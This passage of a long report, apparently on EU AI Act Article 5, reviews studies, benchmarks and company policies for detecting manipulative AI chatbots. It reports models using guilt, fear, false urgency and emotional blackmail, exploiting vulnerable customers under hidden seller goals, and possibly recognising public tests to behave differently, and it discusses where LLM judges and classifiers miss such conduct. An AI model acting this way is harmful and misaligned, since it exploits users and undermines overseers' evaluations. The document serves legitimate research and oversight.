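| Belief flipped | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| Petition signed or adviser requested | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money committed | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Finance was the only domain where the chatbot clearly affected what people did with money. About 62% of the explicit steering group and 60% of the non-explicit group staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of the card readers. This measure probably captures confidence as well as obedience, because participants staked the money on whatever mix of funds they had chosen.

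The ratios for strengthened beliefs in finance are very high largely because the finance cards strengthened few readers' beliefs. Under explicit steering, 49% of finance participants strengthened their belief, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. But the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of their readers, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been more appealing than the analysts' comments on the funds. For flipped beliefs, finance did have the highest percentage under explicit steering, at 65%.

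In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did (50% versus 58%). Participants also found the model less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suggest that its safety training on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, safety training meant for another purpose also made the model less persuasive, but the experiments did not test this.

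### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers took eight cues from the work of El-Sayed and colleagues, after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Four put pressure on the user: appeals to guilt, appeals to exaggerated or invented dangers, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Two create doubt, one about the user's perception and memory and the other about the people and institutions around them, such as the news media. The remaining two are false promises and "othering and maligning", which means disparaging or unfairly blaming another group. None of the eight covers omissions, so the budgeting chatbot's silence about the free repayment plan would not have counted.

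The researchers used an LLM judge to look for these cues in every reply from the policy experiments. They left out finance and health because they had checked the judge only on policy conversations. The check used 499 replies from 271 conversations, some simulated and some from earlier studies with people. Crowd-workers provided 5,401 annotations, and experts and members of the research team provided further labels.

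The judge did well on clear cases that between two and five professors had labelled. It matched their labels 94.8% of the time, with a precision of 92.8%, and found 93.8% of the replies that contained a cue. It did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people relabelled each of these, and the judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time. Its precision was 69.9%, so about three in ten of its flags were wrong by their standard. The published figures pool all eight cues, so they don't show whether the judge detects false urgency as reliably as guilt.

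The human labels are not a firm standard either. On a small sample of the hard cases, the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and -0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable, if conservative, definition of the cues than lay readers do, but 0.15 is still very low. A provider that punished a customer over one borderline reply would have difficulty defending the decision, since even careful readers might disagree about how to classify the reply.

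With these reservations, the judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The model therefore used some manipulative cues even when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt.

The rates were much higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, in simulated conversations where another language model played the user. The researchers put this down mainly to differences between real and simulated users. Automated tests that use simulated users may therefore overstate how often a model manipulates people. In simulations where the model merely helped the user decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies. If each reply independently had that chance of being flagged, about 9% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one flag. A service with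 a million such conversations a day would have some 90,000 to review, most of them presumably harmless.

### More cues without more influence

Explicit steering more than tripled the share of policy replies with a cue, but the experiment found no significant difference in any of the four outcomes. Beliefs became stronger in 56% of participants under explicit steering and 55% under non-explicit steering, and flipped in about 49% and 46%. Almost identical shares donated money. Both versions moved people's beliefs more than the cards did, so the model influenced people with or without explicit steering.

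That does not prove that cues have no effect. With around 650 to 700 people in each group, the comparison of strengthened beliefs could easily miss a real difference of five percentage points. The two prompts also differed in more than the number of cues, because only the non-explicit one told the model not to deceive. Explicit steering had a larger effect in three of the eight comparisons outside policy, namely strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. Nobody counted cues in those experiments, so it is impossible to tell whether the cues were responsible.

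Akbulut and colleagues also found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in the belief or action the model was promoting. Conversations in which the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings were more likely to end in a change of belief. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so these correlations do not show that appeals to guilt backfire. The model may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. The team also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and revised the results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

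A filter that looks for manipulative cues could flag messages that do not persuade people and pass messages that do. Under non-explicit steering, blocking every reply with a cue would have stopped 8.8% of the replies, and there is no evidence that those were the replies that persuaded people. A filter could give more weight to maligning and doubt than to guilt and fear, but the correlations are too uncertain to set those weights. They also come from political topics, and it is not known whether they hold for a decision about a loan.

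Other research also suggests that persuasive replies need not look manipulative. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when their replies contained more facts, which was a main factor, according to the summary by Akbulut and colleagues. Larger models and personalisation mattered less. Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that AI persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, since Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compares AI with skilled human persuaders.

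A filter that lets factual arguments through may be working correctly, since open persuasion with accurate information is lawful. But a reply full of figures can still mislead if some are false or important ones are left out, and a filter for tone would miss this.

Checking the system prompt helps only in some cases. An instruction to use guilt and false urgency is easy to recognise, and a provider could refuse to run it. An instruction that only states a goal, such as telling a bank's chatbot to "recommend the consolidation loan", may look like ordinary marketing, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. Yet in the policy experiments, goal-only instructions changed beliefs roughly as much as explicit instructions to manipulate. A provider could require the chatbot to disclose its goal, but the experiments did not test whether disclosure weakens the effect.

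User feedback may not help much either. After the policy conversations, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. The average was 3.70 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering. They also rated whether its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves, and the averages were 3.64 and 3.50 respectively. On average, people leaned towards trusting a model that had a hidden agenda, and instructions to manipulate lowered their ratings only slightly.

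### Why measure the process at all

The researchers argue that providers should keep counting cues even though they predict influence poorly. They reason that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it disregards their right to think a matter through. They also point out that, before release, a company can reliably observe how its model behaves but not what will happen to the people who later use it.

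The researchers had hoped that counting cues before a model's release could replace expensive studies with people. This would require a close link between cues and effects, which the results do not support, at least for these eight cues. A count can still show that one version of a model behaves differently from the last, or that it follows manipulative instructions it should refuse. Under Article 5, a count is evidence about the technique but provides little evidence about material distortion.

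The efficacy measure also has a gap, because it doesn't show whether a belief changed because of good arguments, manipulation or both. The researchers therefore call it "persuasive" efficacy. Someone who moves money to the stable fund after a sensible explanation of risk counts as a success for the model, just like someone who moves it out of fear.

### Three countries, one model and no real harm

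Results differed by country as well as by subject. India differed significantly from one of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the twelve comparisons in the study's detailed results. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money in the policy and health experiments, although their beliefs strengthened less often.

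Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test for manipulation wherever they plan to offer a system. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons support it only weakly. They combine people who used the chatbot with people who read cards, so they measure how readily people in each country changed their minds or spent their bonus, not how much the chatbot added. The policy questions also differed from country to country. No participants came from EU member states, so a company relying on such results under the AI Act would have to assume that its EU customers resemble the people tested.

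For ethical reasons, the researchers could not cause real damage, so they looked for small, ostensible losses, well short of the significant harm that the Act requires for a ban. They argue that low-level harm to individuals may add up across a society. Most conversations were short, while a companion chatbot may talk to the same person every day for months. The tests covered only text and did not examine highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, the main concern of point (b).

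The experiments also covered only one model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has safety summaries for many newer ones, including Gemini 4 Argon, whose card dates from October 2026. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), King announced that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to repeat the experiments, so other laboratories can run them on current systems. King calls the result a toolkit for measuring manipulation in the real world, but cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next.

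### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google uses such experiments to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Framework is a set of internal rules for severe risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind (2025) published the third version that September, adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model that reaches this level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards.

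Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. A lower alert threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google has not published a number for either, so outsiders cannot tell whether an odds ratio of 4.76 would set off the alert.

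Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how the company applied the rule. It ran an experiment with 610 people in the UK, with 421 in the chatbot condition and 189 reading cards. The model could use manipulative techniques but did not have to. Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative cues than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google concluded that the new model had not come near the alert threshold.

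The company based that decision mainly on efficacy, because the threshold concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It responded to the rise in cues only by promising further monitoring and work on mitigations. A model can therefore become more manipulative in manner without triggering any formal step. The experiment measured petitions and donations on assigned topics. The reasoning of Google's own researchers implies that these results are weak evidence about finance, where the same model later had its largest measured effects.

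Google could still release a model that reached the critical level. It would first have to add safeguards such as further safety training, monitoring and account checks, and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would then decide whether to release the model. It could consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker protection, on the theory that one more such model adds little risk.

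Article 5 makes no such allowance, and it can apply to significant harm to a single person. A model far below Google's threshold could therefore power a banned product. The framework is used to judge whether a model is dangerous at scale, whereas a regulator investigating the budgeting chatbot would examine what the software firm and the bank had done with it.

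## DarkBench and automated tests for manipulative chatbots

An automated benchmark doesn't need the thousands of participants that Google recruited. It sends a chatbot a fixed set of prompts and has an LLM judge label the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to dark patterns, a term from web design for tricks such as fake countdowns and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It looks for equivalents in what a chatbot writes. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of dark patterns in language models.

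### Six categories and 660 prompts

DarkBench has six categories:

- **Brand bias:** the chatbot favours its developer's own products.
- **User retention:** it fosters a sense of friendship that may keep the user coming back.
- **Sycophancy:** it bends the truth to confirm what the user believes.
- **Anthropomorphisation:** it presents itself as a person, with feelings or a private life.
- **Sneaking:** it changes the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased or summarised.
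- **Harmful generation:** it produces dangerous content, such as an essay in praise of starvation diets.

The researchers defined each pattern, wrote some prompts by hand and had language models generate more in the same style. They reviewed the generated prompts and reworded some. They ran each of the 660 prompts once on each of 14 models from five companies. Three judge models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, read each prompt with its reply and answered yes or no for every category.

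Suppose a user writes, "My sister has moved abroad and the evenings are very quiet. Could you chat with me every night?" The chatbot replies, "I'd love that! I'll be waiting for you, and you can tell me things you'd never tell anyone else." A judge would probably flag this reply for user retention, and for anthropomorphisation because a chatbot does not wait for anybody. It would not flag brand bias, sycophancy or sneaking, and harmful generation is arguable. A kind reply that also suggested phoning the sister ought to pass, but the judge is instructed to check whether the chatbot tries to foster a sense of friendship, so a strict judge might flag ordinary warmth.

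DarkBench's categories overlap only partly with Article 5. A chatbot that writes the starvation essay on request is dangerous, but it is not manipulating the person who asked for it. Kran and colleagues left out fake urgency, fake scarcity and hidden costs because they thought language models rarely produce them, so the benchmark would not count the budgeting chatbot's false deadline or its silence about the interest rate.

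### The rates depend on the judge

Three people also labelled 1,680 of the examples. The table shows the share of replies that each judge flagged, averaged over the 14 models, and how closely each judge agreed with the human labels (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
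| Brand bias | 15% | 19% | 29% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| User retention | 49% | 73% | 77% | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Sycophancy | 4% | 8% | 13% | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Anthropomorphisation | 18% | 40% | 35% | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Sneaking | 49% | 66% | 79% | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Harmful generation | 56% | 50% | 55% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| All six | 32% | 43% | 48% | 0.70 to 0.75 |

DarkBench reports that models showed dark patterns in 48% of conversations, which matches the results from GPT-4o, the strictest judge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, the figure for the same replies is 32%. The judges agreed best with people on harmful generation, the category least specific to manipulation, and much less well on brand bias and sneaking. The Gemini judge matched the human labels on sycophancy 89% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. Sycophancy was so rare that a judge answering "no"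 every time would also have matched most of the labels.

The ranking of developers varied less between judges than the rates did. Anthropic's four Claude models had the lowest averages with all three judges. When GPT-4o was the judge, average rates ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Rates for individual behaviors varied far more between models. For example, GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of the relevant replies and Mistral 7B in 1%.

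Judge models can also favour models from the same developer. Gemini rated the brand bias of Google's models more leniently than the other two judges. Using three judges exposes this kind of leniency, but not errors that all three make.

These models are now several generations old. In *DarkBench+* (2026), Liu, Jing and colleagues extended the test to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 models, mostly from 2025. One new category, asymmetry abuse, covers replies that exploit a user's admitted lack of knowledge. On the English prompts, the average rate was 29%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%. User retention remained the most common pattern, at 75%.

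Changes to the test alone can evidently halve a score, so the fall from 48% to 29% does not by itself show that models have improved. Llama 3 70B appears in both tests, and because anyone can download it, the same unchanged model can be tested again. Its average was 61% in DarkBench and 30% in *DarkBench+*, and its rate of anthropomorphisation went from 60% to zero. The newer test uses different prompts and judges and leaves out replies in which a model refused on safety grounds.

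### Letting the conversation run

Both versions of DarkBench grade a single reply, but pressure may build up over a conversation. In a 2025 statement quoted in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test in which one model tries to persuade another for up to 15 turns. It has 472 tasks with a harmful aim, such as a financial scam, and 100 with an ethically neutral one. Human checkers recorded whether the persuader refused. If it went ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its use of each of 15 unethical tactics from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). Human reviewers put the accuracy of these ratings at 92.6%.

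Of the eight models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most harmful tasks, but it used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful tasks does not predict ethical conduct in the tasks a model accepts. The comparison is slightly unfair because each model's tactics were scored only on the tasks it accepted, which differed between models. Claude also graded itself, though apparently without favouring itself.

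The neutral tasks are more relevant to point (b) of Article 5. When the researchers told the persuader about the other party's weaknesses but didn't ask it to exploit them, Claude's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that includes models from 2026. It ran 1,000 four-turn scenarios on 13 models and scored each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as those four but scored lower, so manipulation does not simply increase with ability.

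The strategies also changed as the conversations went on. Models tended to blur or reframe the issue first, then invent facts or authorities, and towards the end use emotional blackmail and exploit the user's dependence. A test that stops after one reply would miss most of these late strategies.

Yue and colleagues report that the more a model manipulated, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of -0.89. But GPT-4o acted as both the user and the judge, so the correlation may reflect how GPT-4o simulates responses to manipulation more than how people actually respond. Akbulut and colleagues tested real participants and found no such clear relationship between cues and effects.

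Some tests also direct the simulated user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) gives each simulated user a vulnerability and an intent, and instructs it to steer the conversation towards that intent. This helps find failures but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a more expensive alternative, in which real participants plan a trip or research a presentation with a chatbot over 13 to 15 turns. The chatbot has five set opportunities to use a dark pattern, each followed by a decision that the researchers can measure.

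### Giving the chatbot a seller's goal

Kran and colleagues could not test the private system prompts of commercial products. This is the main gap for the budgeting chatbot, because the instruction to sell the loan comes from the bank or the software firm. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the strongest recent test of that situation in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take an airline's $150 voucher or a $420 refund.

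The researchers first ask a model 20 times which of two options it recommends, and keep the scenario only if its answers clearly favor one. They then add a system prompt telling the model to get the customer to choose the other option. Finally, they send pairs of customer messages that differ in one sentence. For example, one message says "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and the other says that money is not an issue. A reply counts as exploitative if it uses that sentence as a reason or as pressure to take the option the system prompt promotes.

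To find out whether the goal makes a model target vulnerable customers in particular, the researchers calculate a difference between two differences:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, other customers)

Suppose a goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 1% to 9% for the others. Targeting is then 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 8 points removes the increase that every customer would experience.

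For the nine open models, the actual figure was 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 for those in distress. Customers who admitted knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed knowledge. When given no goal, the open models steered customers towards the seller's option in 13.9% of replies. A one-sentence instruction in the system prompt raised this to 54.1%, and promising them 100 points for each success raised it to 69.3%. Three Gemini models followed the plain instruction in 86% to 91% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1%, whatever the wording.

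A developer that never gave its model a seller's goal in testing would have seen only the 13.9%. In *CogManip*, too, an instruction to pursue a particular outcome made DeepSeek-V3.2 use more emotional blackmail, while GPT-5.4's effect on the simulated user hardly changed. HumaneBench, described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also checks whether models keep to humane principles when instructed to disregard them.

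The test by Jiang and colleagues covers only one reply at a time, in English, with two options, and it does not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. The seller's goal always contradicts the model's own recommendation, so the test does not cover loans that the model would have recommended anyway.

### Can a judge recognise exploitation?

The same study shows how much an LLM judge depends on the information it is given. It labeled the replies with two LLM judges that were given the seller's goal. When the two judges agreed with each other and two human annotators also agreed, the judges' label matched the human one 96% of the time. However, the judges disagreed with each other fairly often, as did the annotators.

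Jiang and colleagues then gave other LLM judges the conversation without the goal and asked them to separate exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk. Half the examples were exploitative, so guessing would score 50%. Small models scored 52% to 53%, and two larger commercial ones about 62%. Small classifiers trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. The classifiers had an advantage because their training and test labels were made in the same way, but the gap is large.

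Even the trained classifiers did worst with vulnerable customers, where detection matters most. For the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% for other customers. This may be because a comforting sentence and a manipulative one can both begin by mentioning the customer's money worries. When the system prompt told the model to hide its goal, classifiers trained on openly stated goals could hardly tell whether a seller's instruction had prompted a reply. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

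This is partly good news for developers, who write the system prompts in their own tests and so can tell the judge what the chatbot was meant to sell. Outsiders who have only the transcript lack that information.

### Training the behaviour down

Developers can also use a benchmark's results in training, for instance by rewarding replies that a judge passes. Kran and colleagues suggested this but did not try it. Few measurements of how training affects these behaviors have been published, and some show increases. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that training models to give the answers people prefer raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking by 0.63, on scales from 1 to 10. People did prefer the resulting models, so a company that trains for user satisfaction may have to counteract its own training reward to lower its user retention score.

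*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes supportive chatbots built to avoid coercion and dependence. Their automated scores were 0.25 higher than those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. In the only human check, a single annotator preferred the new system in 14 of 24 examples, which could easily be due to chance. The comparison model's score also fell from 0.162 on synthetic conversations to 0.037 on ten real ones, so gains on synthetic tests may not carry over to real users.

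The largest recorded difference is between OpenAI's own models. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini pushed the seller's option in 66.9% of replies and GPT-5.4-mini in 31.3%, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never did. GPT-5.4-mini even exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited other customers, and advised one of them not to pay for the seat selection it had been told to sell. Something in the development of these models clearly reduced this behaviour, but the comparison cannot identify what. An easier measure is to change the instructions. In *CogManip*, telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy reduced emotional blackmail and dependence by more than a point each on the ten-point scales, although subtler strategies such as obfuscation increased.

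Training against a public benchmark also weakens it as a test. DarkBench's prompts are online, and many follow an obvious template. A model may learn to answer questions of that form carefully, or recognise them as a test, and behave differently with customers. Developers can guard against this by keeping some prompts private and rewriting them regularly. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, the training has probably improved its benchmark answers more than its general behaviour.

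### Blocking a release and comparing versions

A developer that wants to block manipulative models needs to set a maximum DarkBench score, and which models pass can depend on the judge. With a limit of 40%, ten of the 14 models would pass if Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the judge, but only four would pass if GPT-4o were.

The choice of test matters even more. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first. Among the eight reliable tests, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the three tests in which models were asked to manipulate, it was 0.03. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports a similarly low average correlation of 0.055 across five settings. The model that manipulated most in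 a debate manipulated least in a sales conversation. A good result in one setting is therefore no reason to expect one in another.

Part of the explanation is that these scores reflect both a model's ability to manipulate and its willingness to do so. When Dementaviciute and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all models. A model can therefore be very capable of manipulation and still score low because it usually declines. Its low score is reassuring only if it keeps declining under a customer's instructions.

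Defenders of automated tests can accept most of this and still run them before every release. They argue that a cheap, repeatable test catches regressions, meaning changes for the worse between versions. A judge that is too strict is probably about equally strict with both versions, so the comparison can be sound even if neither rate is accurate. The developer has to use the same judge for both versions, since replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o would raise DarkBench's average by 16 points without any change in the models.

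The test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from noise. If the failure rate on 660 prompts rises from 20% to 26%, the increase is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In a single category of 110 prompts, the same increase is only about one standard error and could easily be noise. Asking each question several times reduces the noise somewhat, but adding more prompts reduces it further.

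This defence is convincing for the job it describes, and it also supports running the test on the finished product as well as the bare model. The software firm could put the bank's system prompt before every question, add questions from customers in debt, and repeat the run whenever the prompt changes. If the bank can edit the prompt without telling the firm, the last result may no longer apply to the chatbot in use, and only monitoring after release would reveal the change.

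## How AI companies monitor their own usage policies

If the bank rewrites the budgeting chatbot's instructions without telling the software firm, the company that supplies the underlying language model may still notice, because the new instructions pass through its servers with every conversation. That company also has its own usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. Customers accept the policy by contract, so the company can cut one off without proving in court that anyone was harmed.

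Two of the largest developers revised their policies in autumn 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, took effect on 12 November, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which govern ChatGPT and its other services, followed on 20 November.

### What the two policies forbid

Both companies forbid manipulation and exploitation, and both restrict the scoring of people, but neither copies the Act's wording.

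| | Article 5 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Listed techniques that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making" | Any use "to manipulate or deceive people" |
| Exploitation | Exploiting age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with material distortion and significant harm | "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals" | Any use "to exploit people's vulnerabilities" |
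| Social scoring | Scores over time that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour | Scores for "trustworthiness or social behavior" given "without notification or their consent" | "evaluation or classification of individuals" by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data |

Neither company's policy requires significant harm for a violation, so both are broader than points (a) and (b) and much easier to enforce from a transcript. Anthropic could suspend the software firm over the chatbot's false deadline without finding out whether any customer had defaulted.

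Anthropic's wording is narrower in other respects. The phrase "to distort behavior" suggests an aim, whereas Article 5 also covers systems that distort behavior unintentionally. The policy's rule on exploitation requires a deceptive or abusive practice, which point (b) does not. An accurately described but ruinous offer to a desperate customer is therefore harder to treat as a violation of the policy than of the Act, although the policy does name predatory lending as an example. The policy is broader on vulnerabilities because it leaves the list open, so loneliness could count, even though the European Commission excludes it from point (b).

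The largest gap concerns scoring. Article 5 has no exception for notice or consent, but a city that openly told residents it was rating their trustworthiness might comply with Anthropic's rule, whose wording leaves unclear whether residents must also agree. Other parts of the policy narrow the gap. Customers must obey applicable law, and if a city uses Claude to recommend who gets benefits, a qualified person must generally review each recommendation and the resident must be told that AI produced it. An earlier Anthropic policy banned "Social scoring" by name, but only as a business use, while the present rule applies to everyone. Anthropic's separate guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, also forbids agents that track people's online behaviour without notice or consent.

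OpenAI's scoring rule is far broader than the Act's because it doesn't require a period of time, unfavourable treatment or an unrelated context. Read literally, it would forbid a teacher from asking ChatGPT to sum up how a pupil behaves in class. OpenAI presumably doesn't enforce it that way, so what it prohibits in practice depends on the instructions it gives its classifiers and reviewers.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to approved partners, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Such an exception gives a public authority no defence under Article 5. Relying on the companies' summaries of the law is also risky. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes the manipulation ban as covering techniques "intended to materially distort" behaviour. A customer who relied on that summary could overlook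 unintended manipulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI now differ on political persuasion. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still bar individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews them before they go out. When a company relaxes a rule in this way, examples that reviewers labelled as violations under the old rule may be lawful and permitted under the new one, but a monitoring classifier trained on the old labels will keep flagging them.

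### Rules trained into the model

Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. It then replaced registration with a mix of automated and manual monitoring, so it now has to infer from traffic what developers used to report. It requires prior approval for a few uses, including law enforcement and services that give third parties direct access to its models.

The first safeguard is the model's training, which comes before any monitoring. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and bars businesses from using Claude to manipulate their customers against those customers' interests. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role. It ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and those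 above users' instructions, and tells models not to steer people towards a hidden agenda of the models' own. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company trains Claude by rewarding replies that reflect such principles and repeats some of them in its consumer app's system prompt.

That update gives test results for election rules. Anthropic wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. A persistent user is therefore more likely to succeed than someone who makes one blunt request. Anthropic also tested whether models could run an influence campaign from start to finish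 without a human. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and one other model completed more than half.

The update contains no comparable figures for consumer manipulation. The best evidence on that is the test by Jiang and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the seller's option while three Gemini models usually did. Differences that large suggest that a developer's choices in training may prevent more manipulation than any later check. Trained behaviour also works even when the company stores nothing. However, the model has only the information in front of it. It can refuse an instruction to invent a deadline, but it cannot check a false statement in the system prompt that the offer ends tonight.

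### Classifiers, clusters and human reviewers

Companies run classifiers on conversations. Some block a reply before the user receives it, and others flag possible violations for later action. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This distinction is sensible because a user can rephrase a question after a mistaken block, but a mistaken ban could shut down a product with thousands of users.

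A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse that someone has trained or instructed it to look for. To notice others, Anthropic analyses conversations in aggregate. It described its tool for this in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each, such as what task the user is working on.
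2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

Researchers who use the tool receive the descriptions and counts but never the conversations. They could learn from a cluster described as "writing urgent loan offers for people in arrears" that Anthropic needs a new classifier, but not which customer was responsible.

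The descriptions are unreliable as measurements. Anthropic's prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so the tool flags more conversations as worrying, including some that are not. Claude also tends to name a problem whenever asked for one, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description, but the check covered only topics. Nobody validated the judgements about behaviour that a search for manipulation needs. Anthropic advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

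People make the more serious decisions. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Florida. In September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Her messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which informed the police, and deputies arrested her at home.

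The company would usually respond to manipulation with a sanction. Anthropic's policy allows it to warn a customer or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI may also withdraw access, and it invites customers to appeal decisions they think are mistaken. Lesser sanctions matter when the customer is a business. Ending the software firm's access would stop the false deadlines, but it would also take the budgeting tool away from everyone who uses it harmlessly, so a warning and a date for fixing the prompt may be the better response.

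### Nine thousand violations and a million false alarms

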